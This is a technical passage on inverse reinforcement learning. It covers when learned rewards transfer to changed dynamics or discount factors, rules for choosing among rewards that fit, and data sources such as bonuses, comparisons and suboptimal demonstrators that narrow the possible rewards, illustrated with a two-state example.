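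Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Redistributing the true reward across next states can leave every expected reward in the old environment unchanged while setting the expected reward in the new one to any value, independently for each state and action whose dynamics have changed. For one state and action, the rewards for the possible next states have to satisfy two equations, one for their average under the old probabilities and one for their average under the new. Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, since both add up to 1, so the two equations always have a common solution. If the dynamics have changed everywhere, any policy can be optimal in the new environment under the learned reward.

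Rewards that fit the old behaviour can conflict even if the new environment changes the transition probabilities of only one action. One such reward gives that action an enormous expected reward in the new environment, and another gives it an enormous penalty, so the two rank policies in nearly opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that the fitting rewards can disagree about the optimal policies and that their STARC distance in the new environment can be arbitrarily close to 1, the same two results as for the discount factor. These theorems cover every behavioural model whose predictions redistribution leaves unchanged, so a noisy demonstrator does not help either. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right ends one square to the right, the upper right or the lower right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average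 as, for example, −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid without slipping, the second reward is −1 for every step to the right.

It may seem implausible that anyone would enjoy slipping and hate arriving. Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and Skalse and Abate agree that their two theorems about dynamics then no longer apply. But potential shaping can still mislead the learner. In the original example, where moves always succeed, shaping R1 with a potential of −50 at B gives rewards of 0 for staying at A, −24 for moving from A, 27 for staying at B and 50 for moving from B. All the shortfalls are the same as under R1. These rewards describe someone who strongly dislikes moving to B but enjoys being there. If moves from A begin to fail 20% of the time, this person would incur the −24 again on every retry. Moving until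 they arrive is worth −2.7 to them, so they would rather stay at A, whereas a person with R1 would keep trying.

### What keeps the loss small

All these theorems describe the worst case, and the misleading rewards they require are often large. In the slipping example, if the repair reduced the risk only from 20% to 19%, the rewards of −4 and 21 would still make moving optimal. Making staying better would take rewards of about −59 for arriving and 241 for slipping. The same is true of shaping. If moves from A start to fail 20% of the time, a potential at B below −26 makes staying look better, but if they fail only 1% of the time, the potential has to be below −596. STARC distances do not depend on the overall size of a reward, so they do not reflect how extreme these rewards are.

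A limit on the size of the reward therefore makes guarantees possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for demonstrators whose noise resembles the MCE model and for rewards that depend on the state and the action. The changes that potential shaping can make to a reward form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. Noisy behaviour hides differences along this subspace, and in the same environment they do no harm. A change in the dynamics tilts the subspace, so part of the hidden difference begins to affect which policy is best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the tilt by the largest principal angle $\theta$ between the old subspace and the new one. The loss in the new environment, with the bonus for varied behaviour included, is at most

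$$\frac{2}{\eta} \max\Big\{ \frac{2\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta \Big\}.$$

Here $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum under the learned reward, $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner allows, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are positive constants that depend on the noise and the environment. The angle shrinks in proportion to the change in the dynamics. In the two-state example, a 20% risk of slipping at A tilts the subspace by about 3 degrees, and a 1% risk tilts it by about 0.14 degrees.

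This is reassuring for small changes, although the constants can be large. A companion result covers every possible environment if the learner has seen demonstrators in two sufficiently different ones. But for problems as small as the two-state example, with rewards between −2 and 2 and an entropy weight of 1, its bound is at best almost 200 million times the learner's error. The constants grow as the demonstrator becomes less noisy, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that they tend to be large.

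For a demonstrator who never errs, they expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain. The two-state example shows why. If moving from B earns 2.49 under R3 instead of 2.4, MS is still the only optimal policy, but the shortfall of moving from B is only 0.01. If staying at B then fails 1.5% of the time in the new environment and leaves the decision-maker at A, moving from B becomes the better choice under this reward. The learner switches to MM and earns 1 under R1, when MS would still have earned 3.49. No number in the learned reward is larger than 2.49, so limiting the size of rewards would not have prevented the mistake. With an even smaller shortfall, a smaller change in the dynamics could cause the same loss. A noisy demonstrator with this reward would move from B on almost half of their visits, which would show the learner that the shortfall is small.

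The learner can also limit the damage by restricting which rewards it considers. If people's rewards were usually simple and the learner were biased towards simple ones, it might never return the strange rewards behind the worst cases. Skalse and Abate discuss this possibility and note that such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it too. They find that, even with a restriction, a Boltzmann model with the wrong dynamics recovers the policy order only if this error has the same effect as a wrong value of $\beta$ for every permitted reward.

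### Transfer in experiments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, measures how well learned rewards carry over to new environments. The experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The noisy experts maximised reward plus an entropy bonus, and each learner saw 100 of their trajectories, either all from one environment or spread over a set of ten. The researchers then planned with the learned reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss. For comparison, they cloned the expert's behaviour in one environment and used the copied policy everywhere. The ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree in one version of the experiment, while in the other some were much more alike than others. The results are averages over 20 runs.

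| Method | Worst loss, evenly different environments | Worst loss, unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behaviour cloned in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward learned in all ten, taken in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |

The reward learned in a single environment did worse than plain copying. This is awkward for the usual argument for IRL, that a reward carries over to new environments where a copied policy does not. But the test was hard, because the reward had a separate number for every state and action and the environments were random, so the learner had no general pattern to use. By contrast, the robot that infers a preference for fast roads in one part of a city assumes that the same few features matter everywhere, and that assumption rules out most of the rewards that would mislead it.

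The same paper proves that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the learner collects more demonstrations. The other comes from differences between rewards that affect the best policy in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any training environment, so more data from the training environments cannot reduce it.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove that second part by assumption. They let the dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of noise change between the two environments, but fix in advance the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy. In the two-state example, suppose the learner knows from noisy behaviour that the shortfalls are 1.5 and 2.5, and also knows that staying at A and moving from B each earn 0. The recipe for constructing rewards then gives optimal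 values of 3 at A and 4 at B, so moving from A must earn 1 and staying at B must earn 2. The learner has recovered R1 completely and can plan with it at any discount factor and under any dynamics, as long as the reward does not depend on the next state.

Hao and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, with no treatment as the anchor. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the altered environment, where it had to plan. At the lowest noise level they tried, estimating the reward first and planning afterwards led to a loss of 0.171 compared with the best policy. Solving both problems together reduced the loss only to 0.168, although the mean squared error in the estimated state values fell from 83 to 7. They assumed the anchor was correct, so these losses come from limited data and imperfect fitting. A wrong anchor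 would add an error that more episodes from the same expert could not remove.

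## Choosing among the rewards that fit, and adding data that narrow them

A learner who needs a single reward function can use a rule to choose one of those that fit, or look for data that eliminate some of them. A rule adds no evidence, because it returns the same reward for everyone who follows MS, whether they have R1, R2 or R3. That reward's ranking of the other policies therefore comes from the rule and the environment. New data can differ between these people, so the learner can reach different conclusions about them.

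### Making the alternatives as bad as possible

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses a rule to choose among the rewards that fit, because the zero reward fits any behaviour. Fischer (2012) describes a simple rule that favours rewards under which any single departure from the demonstrated policy greatly lowers the return. The learner calculates how much better the demonstrated action is than the alternatives in each state, and chooses the fitting reward that makes the sum of these differences largest. Doubling a reward doubles the sum, so the size of the rewards must be limited. Course slides from Brown University (2024) add both a maximum size for each reward and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The result is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

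Ng and Russell's rewards depended only on the state. The same programme also works for rewards that depend on the action. In the two-state example, after the learner has seen MS, the shortfalls of staying at A and moving from B are

$$a = \tfrac12(r_{AM}+r_{BS}) - r_{AS}, \qquad b = \tfrac12(3r_{BS}-r_{AM}) - r_{BM}.$$

The learner keeps every reward between −1 and 1, requires $a$ and $b$ not to be negative, and maximises

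$$a+b-\lambda\sum|r| \;=\; 2r_{BS}-r_{AS}-r_{BM}-\lambda\,(|r_{AS}|+|r_{AM}|+|r_{BS}|+|r_{BM}|).$$

Let $\lambda$ be 0.1. Raising the reward for staying at B by one unit adds 2 to $a+b$ and 0.1 to the penalty, so that reward goes up to 1. Lowering the reward for staying at A or for moving from B adds 1 to $a+b$ per unit, so both go down to −1. Raising the reward for moving from A makes one mistake worse and the other milder by the same amount, so that reward cancels out of $a+b$ and the penalty sets it to 0.

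The programme therefore outputs −1, 0, 1 and −1, with shortfalls of 1.5 and 2.5. These rewards are R1 with 1 subtracted from each, so the learner now ranks every policy correctly if the demonstrator has R1. But the match with R1 is a coincidence that results from the limits. If the demonstrator has R3, the data are the same, so the learner gets the same answer and ranks SS above MM, although MM has a return of 3.4 and SS only 0.5.

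This does not hold at other settings. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a larger penalty gives a simpler reward. With $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, only the reward for staying at B adds more to the objective than the penalty subtracts, and MM and SM tie for last place. Forbidding negative rewards has the same effect. When $\lambda$ is above 2, the programme returns the zero reward, which the rule was meant to avoid.

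Maximum margin methods compare whole policies. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrated policy and the second-best policy. In the example, MS beats SS by $a$, MM by $b$, and SM by more than $a$. The limits on the rewards mean that $a+b$ is at most 4, so the smaller of the two cannot exceed 2. Both equal 2 when the rewards are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which makes SS and MM equally good.

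Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, connect these rules to opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up. But being rational only means picking the best available option, which doesn't require the other options to be as bad as they could be. The better argument for large margins is practical, since with a large margin a planner that stops slightly early or uses slightly wrong dynamics will still find MS.

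### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it on the data. Under the optimality model, the update rules out every reward that doesn't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, because they all predict the observed behaviour equally well. If R1 was twice as probable as R3 before the learner saw MS, it is still twice as probable after a million demonstrations.

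A common prior makes every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely. Under this prior, the probability that SS ranks above MM, given MS, is about 63%. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli instead use the prior that favours no deterministic policy over another. Given MS, the two shortfalls are then independent and equally likely to take any value up to the same limit, so the probability is 50%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, and further observations of MS would not reduce the difference between the two probabilities.

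Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy that minimises the average loss over the rewards that fit. Expected return is linear in the reward, so this means planning with the average of those rewards, called the centroid. For a deterministic expert, the centroid is, up to scale and a constant, 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits, 0 for the other actions there, and 1 divided by the number of actions for every action in unvisited states.

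The learner can determine this from the expert's trajectories without knowing the dynamics. Suppose the expert visits ten states, each on at least 1% of its trajectories. Then about 530 trajectories, if long enough, give the learner a 95% chance of finding the exact centroid.

After MS, the centroid gives the same ranking as maximum margin.

| Rule | Stay at A | Move from A | Stay at B | Move from B | Shortfalls | Order |
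|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme, $\lambda = 0.1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.5, 2.5 | MS, SS, MM, SM |
| Linear programme, $\lambda = 1.5$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | MS, SS, then MM and SM tied |
| Maximum margin | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2, 2 | MS, then SS and MM tied, SM |
| Centroid | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | MS, then SS and MM tied, SM |

If the learner has only seen someone start at B and stay there, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to staying at B, 0 to leaving and 0.5 to either action at A. A planner that uses these rewards and starts at A will go to B. This cautious default is right for R1 but wrong for the person who gets a reward of 100 at A and stays away only because the trip carries a penalty of 97.

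Lazzati and Metelli tried the centroid on a ten-by-ten grid where an expert moved right for a few squares and stopped. They then planned with it in a new environment where each arrow action moved the agent the opposite way, and in some simulations they also closed off certain squares. The resulting behaviour was close to that of a policy built to match the expert's state and action frequencies as nearly as the new grid allowed. The main difference was that the centroid gave all visited states equal weight.

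These simulations started from a policy rather than a true reward, so they measure resemblance to the expert, not loss. Whether that resemblance is desirable depends on what the expert wanted. Choosing "right" where it now leads left makes sense if the expert liked that action, but much less sense if the expert was trying to reach a square. Lazzati and Metelli call their prior a mathematical tool and do not claim that real rewards follow it. They also note that its neutrality between policies may not carry over to the new environment.

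### The same person at another discount factor

An experimenter cannot set how patient someone is, but can end the task at random. If the task stops with probability 0.4 after each step, and the demonstrator knows this, a discount factor of 0.5 becomes 0.3 in effect. At a general discount factor $\gamma$, MS is the only optimal policy exactly when

$$r_{AS} < (1-\gamma)\,r_{AM} + \gamma\, r_{BS} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{BM} < (1+\gamma)\,r_{BS} - \gamma\, r_{AM}.$$

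R3 gives 2.4 for moving from B, which is below the right-hand limit of 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.5 but above the limit of 2.3 at 0.3. Someone with R3 would therefore leave B at 0.3, where alternating between the states is worth 2.97 from B and staying is worth 2.86. If the demonstrator stays at B instead, the learner can rule out R3. R2 still fits this observation, but at 0.51 someone with R2 would stay at A, so the learner can rule it out if the demonstrator moves. Of the three rewards, only R1 fits a demonstrator who follows MS at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.51.

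Many other rewards would still fit even if the learner saw MS at every discount factor between 0 and 1. One example is R1 changed so that staying at A earns −10 and moving from B earns 1.9. MS is still optimal at every discount factor. But at 0.5, staying at A now falls short by 11.5 and moving from B by 0.6, which puts MM above SS, the reverse of R1. As long as the person keeps doing the same thing, each new setting adds only inequalities, and a cone of rewards can satisfy them all.

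Changing the dynamics can help in the same way, and it can also reveal how reward is divided between an action's outcomes. If the demonstrator keeps moving at A after the slipping stops, the learner can rule out the reward function that gives −4 for arriving at B and 21 for slipping back.

### Tasks that make the person switch

The learner can measure an action's shortfall by finding how large a bonus makes the demonstrator switch to it. Suppose the learner offers a known bonus each time the demonstrator stays at A. A demonstrator with R1 keeps moving until the bonus exceeds 1.5, the shortfall of staying. If the learner knows that the shortfall is below 4, it can offer 2 and see the demonstrator stay, then offer 1 and see them move, and keep halving the interval. Ten offers narrow the shortfall to a range of 0.004. A bonus for moving from B gives the other shortfall, and the two together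 give the full policy order. This method works even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, but the bonus must be in units that add to the demonstrator's own reward.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. Their learner designs an environment in which every state but one offers two actions, staying put or leaving for a reference state that has no exit. The reference state's reward is set to 0, and the person's reward for every other state lies between −1 and 1. In each task the learner adds a known reward to each state. The person stays wherever the sum of the known reward and their own is positive, so a single demonstration halves the interval of possible rewards for every state. Seven demonstrations bring each error below 0.01, however many states there are. The number of demonstrations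 grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error.

The method recovers everything about the reward that could affect optimal behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that two state-only rewards have the same optimal policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant, and the reference state fixes that constant. Cao and colleagues say the method also leaves the reward's scale undetermined. This is true if the learner can vary only the environment, but known task rewards fix the scale.

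Few people would let a learner redesign their surroundings like this. If the learner doesn't choose its tasks, it may never identify the reward, because the same task could come up every day. In that case, though, it can copy the behaviour it saw. Amin and colleagues handle the cases in between by counting mistakes. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose more than $\epsilon$.

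The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible, and plans with the reward at its centre. When the learner makes a mistake, its policy is worse than the demonstrated one under the true reward, though at least as good under the reward at the centre. The true reward must therefore lie on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. If the reward has $d$ unknown numbers, the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, whatever tasks come up.

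### Noisy behaviour in two settings

If the demonstrator's choices follow the maximum causal entropy model, observing them in two settings can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, without any search. In each setting, each possible value function corresponds to exactly one reward that matches the observed behaviour. The reward must be the same in both settings, which gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the two settings are enough if these equations determine at least one of the two value functions up to a constant.

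In the two-state example, any two different discount factors meet the condition. The second setting rules out potential shaping, because a potential that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in one setting changes it in the other. The condition fails if the actions don't affect the next state.

Changing the dynamics also works, and it is enough for moves from A to fail 20% of the time in one setting and never in the other. A 1% failure rate would also be enough in principle, but the same sampling error in the action frequencies would then distort the inferred values about 20 times as much. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

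### Demonstrators who are known to be worse

Demonstrators of mixed ability are easier to find than perfect ones. For each demonstrator, Kim and colleagues state a limit on how far the return falls below the best possible, and they keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Each demonstrator adds a linear condition, so adding another can only shrink the set of rewards or leave it unchanged.

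The limits are useful only if the rewards have a fixed scale. If the learner knows that MM loses at most 1, it can rule out R1, under which MM loses 2.5, but not R1 divided by 10. Kim and colleagues therefore require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and they multiply returns by $1-\gamma$. R1 becomes 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 0. On this scale, SS loses 0.25 and MM loses about 0.42.

Suppose the learner has seen MS, knows it is optimal, and now meets someone who follows SS with a stated limit of 0.25. This adds nothing, because on this scale SS cannot lose more than 0.25 under any reward that makes MS optimal. Someone who follows MM with a limit of 0.42 is more useful, because that limit excludes the reward that gives 1 for staying at B and 0 for everything else, under which MM would lose 0.75. But the reward 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 still fits, and MM does better than SS under it.

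Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator whose limit is below $\alpha/n$ always shrinks the set, where $\alpha$ is the share of discounted time they spend on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator used, and $n is the number of pairs already used. The proof uses a reward of $1/n$ for each of the used pairs. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, while the new one falls short of optimal by $\alpha/n$. The condition is not necessary, since the MM demonstrator shrank the set with a limit of 0.42, which is above their $\alpha/n$ of 0.25.

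A limit of this kind can show that a mistake is mild, but not that it is serious. A reward that is equal everywhere makes all policies optimal, so it fits any number of such demonstrators. Kim and colleagues exclude it by choosing the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators and some policy assumed to be much worse. They also let the learner add known performance gaps between demonstrators, which are stronger evidence. If the learner knows that SS beats MM, then $b$ exceeds $a$, which rules out one of the three possible orders.

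The method is attractive because no demonstrator has to be optimal. In one experiment, a 20-by-20 grid had 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew only one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one arithmetic tool and made dummy calls to the other four. A reward model built on a small language model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method.

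The comparison puts that method at a slight disadvantage, because demonstrators who lack knowledge are not noisy in the way it assumes. Kim and colleagues also take the limits as given, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. Their recovery theorems concern rewards that make the best policy optimal, and do not guarantee that these rewards order the other policies correctly.

### Asking which of two outcomes is better

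The learner can also ask the agent which of two gambles it prefers. In the first, a coin toss decides between staying at A for ever and staying at B for ever. In the second, it decides between alternating from A and alternating from B. Under R1 the first gamble is worth 2 and the second is worth 1, which are the returns of SS and MM. An honest answer shows how the agent ranks SS and MM, which the learner could not find out by watching MS for any length of time.

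Skalse and colleagues show that if the learner knows a person's preferences over all such gambles, the reward function can still be changed only by scaling it or by potential shaping with the same potential at every possible starting state. The exception is rewards the process can never reach, which remain open. In the two-state example, both states are possible starts, so the shaping only adds a constant, and the learner knows R1 up to its unit and zero point. Gambles reveal more than behaviour here because they let the person compare starting states, which a demonstrator cannot choose.

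Noisy comparisons can reveal still more. Suppose the probability of preferring one piece of a trajectory to another follows the Boltzmann formula, with returns in place of action values. Comparing a single step with no step then measures that step's reward. With $\beta = 1$, a person with R1 prefers the move from A over no step 73% of the time, and the log-odds of 73% are 1, which is the reward for that move. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible pieces determine the reward of every possible step. These comparisons also rule out redistribution, because each piece shows which outcome occurred.

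It is an ideal case, because it needs the same question asked many times, answers that follow the formula exactly, and people who can say whether a single step is better than nothing. If the same person answered without error, the learner could recover only the order, not the sizes.

### When two sources together beat either

One source of data is at least as informative as another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates. Two sources are incomparable if each separates some pair that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, because the combination separates every pair that at least one of them separates, including the pairs that the other misses.

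Observing optimal behaviour at discount factors of both 0.5 and 0.3 can rule out more rewards than observing it at either one alone. The data at 0.3 are needed to separate R1 from R3, and the data at 0.5 are needed to separate R1 from a version of R2 that gives 5.1 for staying at A. That version leads to MS at 0.3, as R1 does, but to SS at 0.5.

The theorem concerns all possible rewards, though, not the particular person the learner is watching. Suppose someone follows MS at discount factors of 0.3 and 0.5, and the learner adds observations at 0.4. The new source is incomparable with the old pair, since some people switch policy between 0.3 and 0.4 and others between 0.4 and 0.5. But both conditions for MS change linearly with the discount factor, so this person must also follow MS at 0.4, and the learner gains nothing from the new observations.

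Skalse and colleagues suggest that, within a single environment, most data sources seem to leave similar ambiguity about the reward. For example, a learner who knows a Boltzmann-rational policy can already work out the optimal actions, so with unlimited noisy demonstrations of this kind, perfect ones would add no information. The researchers expect combining data from different environments to help more.

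### Assuming that the reward is simple

Assumptions about the form of the reward can shrink the set of rewards that fit, much as data do. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only one unknown weight per feature. Another assumption is sparsity. In the two-state example, the sparsest reward that makes MS the only optimal policy has one nonzero value, a positive reward for staying at B. A learner who assumed sparsity would attribute that reward to someone with R2, who dislikes every step spent at B.

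Shehab and colleagues use sparsity in a harder problem, where the reward may change from step to step before a known deadline. They assume maximum entropy demonstrators. Without further assumptions, the learner could choose a different value for every state at every step and still explain the behaviour, so they look for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. While the reward stays the same, the approaching deadline helps to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

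Their algorithm starts at the last step and extends a stretch backwards for as long as a single fixed reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new stretch. A reward that explains a long stretch also explains any part of it, so ending a stretch early never saves a change later. The algorithm therefore finds the minimum number of reward changes in polynomial time.

In a five-by-five grid with 50 steps and five changes of reward, the algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy. When given sampled behaviour, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five. It found 3.5 changes on average with one million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000.

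Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming that the changing rewards are mixtures of a few unknown features. They learned a reward in an open grid, used it to plan in a grid with blocked paths, and measured how well the resulting policy predicted an expert's behaviour there, using a log-likelihood in which higher is better. The learned reward scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250. Reusing the policy from the open grid scored −1.285, and a method that assumed an unchanging reward scored −1.324. The test was designed to satisfy the mixture assumption, since its true reward was a changing mixture of two features, one for a home square and one for water.
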